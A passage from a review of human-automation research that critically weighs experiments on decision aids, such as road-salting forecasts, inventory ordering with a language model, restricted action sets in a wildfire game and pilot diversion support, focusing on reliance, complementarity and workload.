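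The workload result bears most directly on the claim that recommendations ease decisions, and it is weak. Onnasch and colleagues report a p-value of .056, just above the usual threshold of .05. But the test statistic in their table, t = −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about .11 on the one-sided test they used, twice the printed figure. The average is therefore quite compatible with no effect on rated workload. The two experiments that found a rise in workload found large ones (+.80 and +.91).

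### The step from analysis to action

The best-known result concerns the boundary between the second and third of the four stages of automation, where a system goes from analysing a situation to selecting an action. Onnasch and colleagues report that, in the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation correlated +.68 with performance while the system worked and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.34 across all the experiments. They infer that people are much more vulnerable to breakdowns when a system takes over some or all of the choice, because choosing an action oneself helps to maintain situation awareness.

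The −.90 rests on two experiments. According to the paper's own table, only Manzey and colleagues (−.82) and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (−1), measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of the three are also authors of the meta-analysis. The sleep-loss study was also unusual, since its purpose was to test aids on people who were short of sleep. The seven other experiments with breakdown data average about −.17. (The +.68 is hard to reproduce too, as the table's values for the six experiments average +.74.)

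Two small studies from one group can't establish where the risk jumps. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues provide better support for a boundary between information and recommended actions. All three studies found that wrong advice did more harm when it recommended an action, and they covered three different tasks and both students and pilots. The meta-analysis counted only a complete breakdown as failure, and its table has no breakdown figure for these three studies. So the evidence that recommendations make wrong advice more harmful is stronger than the evidence that they leave people less able to work without the system.

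The six experiments provide even less evidence about workload, which three of them measured with ratings. Rated workload fell strongly with automation in the study by Manzey and colleagues (−.91), fell slightly in the command-and-control study (−.33), and didn't change in the sleep-loss study. In the two studies that found a fall, the ranking included people working unaided. The fall could therefore mean that working with any aid was easier than working without one, not that a recommendation was easier to use than an information display.

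### The dispute over levels of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skilled work. Only four of its 18 experiments tested people other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning present the results of these four experiments and add one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator.

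| Experiment | Participants | Main task, system working | After a breakdown | Rated workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel, not experts in the task | −.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
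| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

Only the pilots did better with more automation. The nuclear operators, who worked with four levels of automated procedures, showed no change in performance or workload. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the effect's predictions in complex work. They add that dropping these studies would probably make the model look better at predicting how students perform after a few hours of training.

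Their table is weak evidence against the trade-off, however. Four of its five rows have no figure for performance after a breakdown, which is when the trade-off predicts harm. The ranking method also turns every non-significant difference into a tie, and studies of scarce experts tend to be small, so a real but modest effect could easily appear as zero. The row for Sarter and Schroeder records only how pilots did when the aid was right, and omits their finding that pilots with wrong recommendations did worse than pilots with none.

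Kaber, whose paper prompted the criticism, agrees that individual experiments conflict and that the field needs studies closer to real operations. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still defends the models as handy and the best researchers can offer designers, and wants more detailed versions that would predict better. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, because after 65 years they suspect the concepts are wrong. They argue that a complex system combines many automatic functions, and that its behavior doesn't follow from a position on a scale.

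Practitioners are also divided. A working group reporting to the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had adopted and then abandoned fixed levels of automation for the flight deck, because pilots combine the functions in ways that don't fit a simple order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. But the engineering body SAE has adopted a scale of levels for automated driving, which Kaber cites in favor of the models.

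The disagreement is about whether one scale can predict performance across different kinds of work. Comparing information with recommendations doesn't require such a scale. A designer can test two versions of a particular screen, one that shows the chance of ice and one that recommends which roads to salt, with the people who will use it.

### What student participants can show

Experiments with students can show that a display causes a difference, because the experimenter assigns displays at random, gives everyone the same events and knows the right answer. If wrong recommendations hurt students' performance more than wrong information does, the form of the advice is the likely cause. Such experiments can also reveal behavior that would be hard to observe at work, such as whether someone looked at the raw data before accepting a diagnosis.

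The size of the effect may not carry over from students to experts. Students learn a task in hours and have no professional habits of checking. They also can't fall back on years of manual practice when the aid fails, so their losses could be larger than an expert's. But their losses could also be smaller, because they haven't spent years with a system that is nearly always right. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments with experts are too few to detect much.

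Imperfect aids affect professionals too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. When the automation was imperfect, their performance got significantly worse and they became more confident that they could manage without it. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people doing a conflict-detection task were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. In both studies the aid judged whether there was a conflict, so people can over-rely on an aid's analysis as well as on its recommended actions.

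Under-reliance also occurs in the laboratory. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* reports two experiments in which people with a decision aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Experimenters can measure this failure of complementarity only because they know the right answers.

Simulator experiments usually make an aid's errors far more common than they are in practice, because a rare error might not occur in a session of a few hours. An aid that is wrong on 30% of approaches would never reach a cockpit, and people soon notice that it fails. Short sessions also limit what a study can show about practice. The flight-planning study took three hours per pilot, about half of it training, and four decisions with a new tool can't show whether decisions feel easier after long use.

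## Laboratory experiments in weather, ordering and forecasting tasks

The main concern in simulator studies is that people follow bad recommendations, but students making dozens of routine choices for small stakes more often err by ignoring good advice. In these tasks, experimenters can also calculate how much a person loses by doing so.

### Salting roads with and without advice

The salting decision used as an example so far resembles an experimental psychology task that Roulston and colleagues devised in 2006. The participant manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night she reads a temperature forecast and either pays $1,000 to salt the roads or risks a penalty if they freeze.

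*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports a series of experiments with this task. In the first, the penalty was $6,000, so salting paid off whenever the chance of a freeze was 17% or more. Each of 304 students decided whether to salt on 120 nights and was told the actual temperature after every decision. All of them saw a single forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, a third also saw it as a number of days out of 100, and a fourth also saw a decision aid's recommendation to salt or not. The aid applied the 17% rule, so its advice always had the lowest expected cost.

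LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, which removes the effect of luck. The table shows how much higher the expected cost per night was than it would have been with the best choices. The last two columns cover only nights when the chance of freezing was near the threshold, between 10% and 23%.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Extra cost per night | Trust in the forecast (1–5) | Salted when it wasn't worth it | Didn't salt when it was worth it |
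|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Chance of freezing, in percent | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of freezing, in days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Both groups that saw the chance of freezing did significantly better than the group that saw only the temperature. The recommendation group didn't, although with fewer than 40 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a saving of $37 a night. On average, students followed the aid for three nights before departing from its advice.

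The right-hand column shows that students who saw a bare probability were the most likely to leave the roads untreated when salting was worthwhile. Those who reported using a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The aid did that calculation for its users, but they mostly disregarded it.

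All four groups did worse than they would have by salting every night without reading the forecast, which would have lost less than $40 a night compared with the best choices. The payment rule may be part of the reason. Students earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. A student who salted every night finished with exactly $24,000 and earned nothing, and there was no penalty for finishing lower. Leaving the roads unsalted could therefore make sense for a student even when it was a bad choice for the imaginary town. A real road manager has much more to lose from an untreated freeze, so the experiment probably exaggerates risk-taking. The payment rule is less of a problem for the comparison between displays, because it was the same for every group.

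The ranking in the table also depends on which forecasts the students saw first. For half of the nights, LeClerc doubled the spread of the forecast errors. On those nights the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so the aid always recommended salting. The table covers the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who started with the less accurate ones, the display made no significant difference, and the students with recommendations had the smallest losses on the nights with poor forecasts ($382, against $452 for those who saw a percentage). People may need early experience of good forecasts before a probability helps them much.

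### Explaining the advice, or adding the probability

In a second experiment, LeClerc tested two explanations meant to make the advice more convincing. Some students read how the aid worked out its 17% threshold. Others read that following the advice would pay off in the long run, even though it would often look wrong on a given night. Neither explanation raised trust significantly or made decisions much cheaper. When forecasts were accurate, decisions cost an average of about $1,075 a night with either explanation, $1,082 with advice alone and $1,094 without advice.

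The mathematical explanation gave the threshold but not the chance of freezing that night, so students still couldn't check the recommendation. This fits the theory that explanations help only when they make checking easier. Plain advice did have some effect on nights near the threshold, when students who received it made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for those with no advice.

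A third experiment combined the recommendation with the chance of freezing. Costs averaged $1,034 a night for students who saw the chance as a percentage, $1,054 for those who saw it as days out of 100, and $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concluded that the combination kept the advantages of both. But no group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show what the advice added. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier conference summary of three such experiments, reported that people given both advice and a probability did no better than people given the probability alone.

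### Good advice that usually looks wrong

Students probably ignored the aid partly because it seemed to waste their money. Over the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, it recommended salting 42 times, and the roads froze on only 17 of those nights. The other 25 recommendations were false alarms, but each was the best choice given what anyone could have known, because a missed freeze costs several times as much as salt.

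LeClerc tested whether fewer false alarms would help. This time 388 students made decisions for 60 nights, and the penalty was $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was 20%. Depending on the group, the aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and half of the groups also saw that chance. The table gives the average cost per night and, for comparison, the cost of following the aid exactly.

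| Aid recommends salting from | Share of "salt" advice followed by no freeze | Following the aid exactly | Students with advice only | Students with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only the temperature averaged $1,084. Adding a probability to the advice saved about $50 a night overall. It also raised trust and made students more likely to follow the aid.

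Reducing false alarms had much less effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) conclude that slightly lowering the false alarm rate had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality, and that very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Under the theory of partial adherence, a system should sometimes recommend something other than the best plan. In this experiment, a less cautious aid, with its threshold at 30%, didn't produce significantly better decisions than the correct one.

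Students did better than the aid in one case, when it recommended salting only from 40%. Following it exactly would have cost $1,138 a night, but students with advice alone averaged $1,042 because they salted on extra nights. Their reluctance to follow the aid saved money here because its threshold was badly wrong, but it cost them money when the threshold was right. Students trusted the aid more as false alarms became rarer, and they trusted the 40% aid most, although it gave the worst advice.

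Some people may need advice more than others because they find probabilities hard to use. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, examined numeracy, or skill with numbers, in three further road-salting studies. More numerate people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. But when she removed the other predictors from the analysis, they did better with every forecast format, which suggests that numeracy helps people choose a strategy as well as read a forecast. Numerical forecasts did not substantially harm any group, which weakens the case for hiding the numbers from less numerate people and giving them only an instruction.

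LeClerc recorded choices, trust ratings and students' own temperature estimates, but no decision times or workload ratings, so these results don't show whether advice makes decisions easier. Each student played a whole winter in one sitting. A road manager who follows sound advice for several winters has far more time to see that it works, but also more time to tire of false alarms.

### Ordering stock before demand is known

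Salting is a yes-or-no choice, but in ordering tasks people choose a quantity, so they can partly follow a recommendation. The simplest ordering task is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must order stock for a single period before it knows demand.

Suppose a shop buys bags of ice for $1, sells them for $4 and loses whatever melts. Each missed sale costs $3 in profit and each unsold bag costs $1, so the order with the highest average profit covers demand in 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of weeks. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 120 bags, the shop should order 100. Choosing the order with the best average result is called stochastic optimisation. Robust optimisation instead protects against bad cases without relying on exact probabilities. One strict version would order only 40 bags, because the shop is certain to sell them. A manager may find 40 too timid or 100 too risky, so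 she won't necessarily accept the better calculation.

*Behavioral Responses to Robust vs. Stochastic Optimization Recommendations in Inventory Decisions* (2025), a poster presented in Eindhoven, describes the design of an online experiment but reports no results. Participants play an "ice bag ordering game" with no recommendation, a robust one or a stochastic one. The researchers also vary the costs and whether the history covers 12 or 60 weeks. The poster doesn't list workload or decision time among the things to be studied.

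### A language model between the ordering rule and the person

Most shops order repeatedly, carry leftover stock forward and wait for deliveries. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a task with these features to separate the contributions of a classical ordering rule, a language model and a person.

The rule calculates the average and spread of past demand and sets a target for total stock, including orders on their way. It then orders enough to reach the target, up to a cap. It assumes demand is steady and deliveries arrive as promised. The language model receives the same figures along with a product description and the date, so it can account for, say, the end of the swimwear season.

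Baek and colleagues first tested the two without people on 1,320 cases, some invented and some based on sales at the clothing retailer H&M. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the average scores were:

- 0.445 for the rule alone
- 0.494 for the language model alone
- 0.501 when the language model estimated demand and the rule calculated the order
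- 0.538 when the rule made a recommendation and the language model decided

The averages combine cases with known delivery times and cases with uncertain deliveries, where results differed. When deliveries took a known time, the best method was to have the language model forecast and the rule turn the forecast into an order. On invented cases of this kind, this method scored 0.709, against 0.677 for the rule alone and 0.630 for the language model alone. When deliveries could be late or never arrive, the rule scored only 0.154 because it kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. The language model scored 0.385 when it could override the rule. In one case, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in transit, but the language model inferred that several shipments were lost and ordered 210.

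When demand was steady, the language model sometimes treated a single high week as a lasting change. Its forecasts used the context well, but its orders hardly reflected what a shortage or a surplus would cost. As the best service level rose from 50% to 95%, the share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the rule, but only from 74% to 76% under the language model. The gains also varied with the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the language model that could override the rule did slightly worse than the rule alone on invented cases with known delivery times (0.673 against 0.677).

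The second part was a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each played up to three games, each with a different product and a different way of sharing the work. The products were swimwear, a blazer and trousers. One in four orders for the trousers never arrived.

| Who made the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
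| Language model, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the language model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Adding a person to the rule raised the score by 0.090, and adding the language model raised it by 0.106. Adding both raised it by 0.158, less than the sum of the two, so their contributions overlapped. Baek and colleagues similarly explain that people improved on the language model by using the same kind of judgement that let it improve on the rule. They reacted to sudden changes in demand, ordered fewer blazers for the summer and noticed that trousers weren't arriving. Because people and the model noticed different things on different occasions, the combination did better than either alone.

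People added the most when they made each order themselves. When they could only send the language model written guidance every four periods, the average score was 0.464, lower than the model's 0.482 without guidance. Participants gave sensible advice, such as ignoring stock supposedly in transit, but that didn't make up for losing control of the orders. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between guiding the model and placing the orders directly.

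People given both recommendations did about 10% better than the stronger of the other two arrangements, which is good evidence of complementarity on average. But people in the "person alone" arrangement had seen the rule's recommendation. Nobody played unaided, so the experiment can't show whether that recommendation improved or worsened people's performance.

Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 20% of people did better with the language model than either they or the model would have done alone. This estimate is less secure because it is inferred from the largest gap between two groups' score distributions, as no participant played the same game both ways. With about 62 games in each group, chance could produce a gap of around 10 percentage points even if the two distributions were identical. A direct estimate of the average benefit to individuals was positive but not quite significant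 (p = 0.064).

The road-salting aid already used all the relevant information, so students had none to add, and overriding it usually made things worse. The ordering rule, however, missed factors that a person could see. Frequent overrides can therefore mean wasted advice in one setting and useful correction in another.

The game logged the time of every order, but the main results cover only profit, not decision times or workload. The omission matters because the best-scoring arrangement also gave people the most to read, with two recommendations and a written explanation in every period. Participation was voluntary and didn't affect grades, so participants had nothing to lose by ordering badly. A buyer with hundreds of products might well stop reading the explanations, and the gain over the language model alone would then depend on which products she still examined.

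### Combining two recommendations with a first guess

A person may also have to combine recommendations that disagree. In the online experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled as coming from the organisation's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. All the advice was fixed in advance for each task, so the experiment measures how people responded to the labels and numbers, not how well any real AI system advised them.

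When participants saw recommendations from both AI sources, the best-fitting formula put roughly one-third of the weight on their own first forecast and divided the rest between the two sources. Because participants' own forecasts still counted, shifting the organisation's advice to offset the assistant's didn't eliminate the errors. In the earlier example, the organisation recommends 80 to offset the assistant's 120. If the employee's first guess was 130 and she gives all three numbers equal weight, she ends up at 110 instead of 100, because a third of her own error remains.

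The organisation also has to guess whether she will consult the assistant at all. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the organisation can steer her exactly to its target if she always consults the assistant or never does, but not if it is unsure. For example, suppose the target is again 100, and half of the employees consult an assistant that suggests 120 and give its suggestion half of the weight. The best single recommendation then leads to a final answer of 96 from employees who don't consult the assistant and 108 from those who do.

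To study this choice, Liu and Sinchaisri made the assistant's advice harder to get. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code of four to ten characters within eight or ten seconds to see it. Some didn't try, and others tried and failed. Small obstacles, and not only trust, can thus determine whether advice has any influence. But all participants got the codes in the same order, shortest first, so a change in how often they consulted the assistant over these rounds could come from code length, practice or fatigue. The time limits made access harder but didn't measure workload. The 32 main rounds also can't show whether an employee who consults an assistant every day would come to trust her own first forecast less.

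## Experiments on the form of advice: one recommendation, several options or a restricted choice

People can disregard a single recommendation or a set of options, as they always could in the salting and ordering experiments. A restricted set lets them choose only from the actions that the system allows. If the set contains only one action, the dispatcher has no choice, whereas she can override a single recommendation. Five experiments published between 2022 and 2025 bear on these designs, but none compares all three on the same task, so any ranking has to draw on different tasks and different people.

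### How a system builds a restricted set

Restricted sets first appeared in classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis. The system shows a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the expert must pick one. One way to build the list is conformal prediction. The designer uses the model's scores for the right answers in past cases to set a cut-off score, so that the list will contain the right answer in, say, 95% of new cases, provided they resemble the old ones.

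Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor alone is right 70% of the time. If she must choose from a list that contains the right answer in 95% of cases, and she picks it in 85% of those, she is right 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81% of the time. In the 5% of cases where the list omits the right answer, she is certain to be wrong, even if she would have found it alone.

The attraction of this design is that the expert doesn't have to know when to trust the model. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied it to tasks in which each decision affects the next. Their system works as follows:

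1. An AI agent gives every available action a score, which estimates how well things will turn out if the person takes it.
2. The system rescales the scores to run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best.
3. It adds a small random boost to every score except the best one.
4. It keeps each action whose boosted score is within a distance ε of the best, where ε is a number between 0 and 1.
5. The person picks one of the remaining actions, the situation changes, and the system starts again.

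Suppose five actions have scaled scores of 1.0, 0.93, 0.80, 0.40 and 0 (the worst action always scores 0). If ε is 0.1 and there is no boost, the cut-off is 0.90, so the person can choose between the top two actions. If ε is 0, only the top action remains and the AI in effect decides. If ε is 1, the person can choose any of the five.

The boost was typically only 0.01 in the experiment, so an action with a score of 0.89 would get into the set about a third of the time and one with a score of 0.80 practically never. The boost is there to make the average result change gradually as ε changes, and Straitouri and colleagues prove that it does. Without it, a slight change in ε could suddenly add an action in many situations at once.

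This makes it possible to find a good value of ε with a bandit algorithm, which tests several values and concentrates further tests on the ones that do well. Each test is a whole game that someone plays with one value of ε. The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It then drops any part whose average result is too far below the best, halves the remaining parts and tests their midpoints. It keeps dropping and halving parts until it reaches a set number of games.

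The search needs a lot of games. The run that Straitouri and colleagues illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, more than the 16,000 that people played, so the algorithm must have reused recorded results. A town that makes salting decisions on a hundred nights a year couldn't tune ε this way, and its dispatchers might change their habits before the search was over.

In the salting example, the expected costs from the first section give the following sets when ε is 0.1 and there is no boost.

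| Chance of freezing | Score: nothing | Score: bridges only | Score: all roads | What the dispatcher can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | Nothing or bridges |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.77 | Bridges |
| 39% | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | Bridges or all roads |
| 45% | 0 | 0.94 | 1 | Bridges or all roads |

Unlike a single recommendation such as "salt the bridges", the set shows her the second-best option on the 12% and 39% nights, when the decision is close. On the 30% night it shows only one option, so she can see that, by the system's estimate, no alternative is close.

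### The wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested their system with 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten games. The screen showed a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where there were more trees. A burning tile that the player did not put out burned out after three steps. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

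The AI agent was trained on 150,000 simulated games. The system faded the burning tiles it excluded, and players couldn't select them. Each game used one of about 40 values of ε, which ranged from giving players no choice to giving them complete freedom.

The best value was about 0.1. With it, players did 29.65% better than people without support and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure counts each lost tile as minus one point, so "30% better" means roughly 30% less forest lost, not 30% more saved. If the AI alone lost 40 tiles a game, people with restricted sets would lose about 39 and people alone about 56. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the AI, and the players' own choices saved perhaps one more tile.

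The 2% margin over the AI alone is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and still counts as complementarity, which is hard to achieve. But Straitouri and colleagues chose the best value of ε and measured its advantage on the same games. The best of 40 settings will look a little better than it is, because luck affects which one scores highest, and this matters more for a margin of 2% than for one of 30%. They also argue that the method should do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone, because the search includes both extremes. With ε = 1 the person can choose freely, and with ε = 0 the choice is left almost entirely to the AI. This depends on finding the right value, and on people continuing to choose as they did during the search.

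The experiment recorded the state of the forest, the player's action and the points at each step. It didn't measure decision times or workload. Choosing between two tiles is probably easier than choosing among fifteen, but the study can't show whether restricted sets reduce the burden of deciding.

### When the best action is missing

Straitouri and colleagues did not separately analyse the moments when the system excluded the best action. The average results include those moments, so restriction helped overall in this game. But the players and the AI saw the same map, so players never had outside information that made an excluded tile the right choice.

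A dispatcher may well have such information. Suppose the big match falls on the 30% night, and a freeze with only the bridges salted would cost $3,000, not the $1,500 in the system. Salting the bridges now has an expected cost of $400 + 0.3 × $3,000 = $1,300, while salting all roads still costs $1,000. With a recommendation, she could override the system and save $300. With the restricted set she can't, because "all roads" scored 0.77 and the cut-off was 0.90. Keeping that option on her screen would require an ε of at least 0.23, which would also let in more poor choices on other nights.

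Conformal prediction lets a designer set a target rate for leaving out the right answer, but ε doesn't, because it measures only how close an action comes to the one the AI rates highest. If the AI badly underrates the right action, a slightly wider set will still leave it out.

One remedy would be a button that reveals the excluded actions. But that would turn the restricted set into an option set, and the dispatcher would again have to judge when to trust the system, which restricted sets are meant to make unnecessary. Straitouri and colleagues suggest letting ε vary with the situation and say that high-stakes uses would need additional attention to safety.

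### What restriction does to the person

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, studied how restricting people's choices affects them. Their 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone encountered a problem, such as strong wind or a failing battery. At the end of each video, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on their group, participants could select one, two, four or all six actions, with the others greyed out. After each choice, they explained their decision and learned whether the drone had crashed.

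In the first nine rounds, only one action would save the drone, and it was always available. People who could select only that action therefore chose correctly almost every time. They also decided faster than the other groups and rated the task as less demanding than people with four or six options did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did.

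Participants filled in questionnaires after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. The table shows average ratings for rounds 1 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the regression coefficients that Faas and colleagues report.

| Actions available | Felt autonomy | Meaningfulness | Task load | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 4.0 s → 2.9 s |
| Two | 4.6 → 4.8 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 4.5 s → 3.6 s |
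| Four | 4.5 → 4.8 | 5.0 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 3.9 s → 3.5 s |
| Six | 4.8 → 5.1 | 5.3 → 5.4 | 3.6 → 3.5 | 4.1 s → 3.6 s |

The groups' ratings began fairly close together. By the ninth round, people without a choice felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than at the start, while everyone else's ratings had risen slightly. Restricting the options saved some effort, but at most 0.4 points on the seven-point scale by the ninth round. Task load fell a little with practice in every group and didn't clearly fall faster for people with fewer options, so there is no sign that restriction makes decisions progressively easier.

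Going from one action to two affected how people felt much more than going from two to six. Faas and colleagues suggest that systems might be able to exclude bad actions without harming motivation, as long as people keep some choice. They also warn that a company could offer pseudo-choices that make people feel autonomous while changing nothing important.

In the first round, people with two options chose correctly only about half the time, as they would have by guessing. This is probably because the wrong option was one that people in an earlier study had often picked. A short list that contains the right answer and the most tempting wrong one may not be much easier to choose from than a long list. Overall, accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

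The effect on motivation is less clear. The number of options made no significant difference to how much people enjoyed the task, though they had only about ten minutes of real interaction with the system. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with a rate of correct decisions about five percentage points higher. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that autonomy may help performance. Performing well could equally increase felt autonomy, since people who know what to do, and who have just saved a drone, probably feel more in control.

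The simulated AI in this experiment never excluded the right action when there was one, so the accuracy results are a best case for restricting choice. In the tenth round, no action could save the drone, and felt autonomy fell to about 3.9 among people who could choose only one action. But that round doesn't show what happens when someone can see the right action on the screen and can't select it.

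People at work may not accept this. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decision to the applicant. Some began to manipulate the information to influence the result. A company that measured only adherence would have missed this, because the officers would have appeared to comply fully.

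### Showing what the system expects to happen

A recommendation might be easier to check if each option appeared with its predicted outcome, such as the expected cost of salting the bridges or of salting everything.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a pilot study with 121 online participants who had no special knowledge of lending. Each decided on 12 loan applications from a real lending platform. They saw six facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and credit score, and an AI recommendation to lend or not. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice, and a third saw how much weight the AI gave each fact. The recommendation was right for eight loans and wrong for four. Participants weren't told which, but they had practised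 on three loans, including one where the AI was wrong.

| What people saw with the recommendation | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| Weight of each fact | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

(The first and third figures for correct advice follow from the other two columns.)

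People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong advice more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size or produced the difference by chance. Most of the increase came from loans that the AI predicted would lose money. They followed 80.6% of the recommendations on these loans, compared with about 70% in the other groups (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

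Showing predicted outcomes did not change overall accuracy because the group that saw them followed more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. If the same shifts held for a system that was right 95% of the time, showing predicted outcomes would raise accuracy by about three percentage points. More reliance is therefore not always bad, though it would be if the rare errors were very expensive.

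All three groups scored close to 66.7%, the score anyone would have got by accepting every recommendation. There was no complementarity with or without an explanation.

A predicted outcome may do little to help people check a recommendation, because both come from the same model. If the model is wrong about a borrower, it will recommend the wrong action and also predict a profit or loss that supports it. A person who takes the dollar figure as further evidence counts the same evidence twice. The expected cost of $850 on the salting screen would mislead a dispatcher in the same way unless the screen also showed the losses assumed in calculating it.

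### Pilots choosing where to divert

The participants in these three studies were mostly amateurs at their task. *Beyond Recommendations*, which Zhang and colleagues designed around pilots' own steps, tested 32 professional airline pilots with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot sat alone at a flight simulator and had to choose another airport in each of three emergencies.

All the pilots had a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also got up to three ranked recommendations once the emergency began, and could edit the criteria behind them. Eight more had "continuous support", which marked possible problems at the surrounding airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The last eight had continuous support followed by recommendations. The recommendations were a set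 of options rather than a restricted choice, since pilots could choose any airport.

In the first emergency, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. All three versions with support led to faster decisions than the table alone. Decisions were slightly slower with recommendations alone than with continuous support, but not significantly. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.07), and pilots with the table alone were about as fast as those with only one kind of support. In the third, the destination airport closed an hour before landing. The pilots were not in a hurry, and decision times did not differ significantly between the versions.

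In the third emergency, on a flight to Hamburg, the system's top recommendation was nearby Hanover. But every other flight to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and Hanover was running out of space. The system didn't take traffic into account, and pilots knew that it considered only what the table showed. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

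| Version | Decision time saved after engine failure, against the plain table | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 s (p = 0.07) | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 99 s (p = 0.03) | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 s (p = 0.006) | 3 of 8 |

The difference between six pilots and one gives p = 0.02 on a one-sided test. A standard correction for comparing three versions with the plain table would raise that to about 0.06, but the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier flight-planning study, where more pilots took a poor route when the computer suggested it. The other two versions didn't differ significantly from the plain table, and eight pilots per group are too few to rank the three kinds of support.

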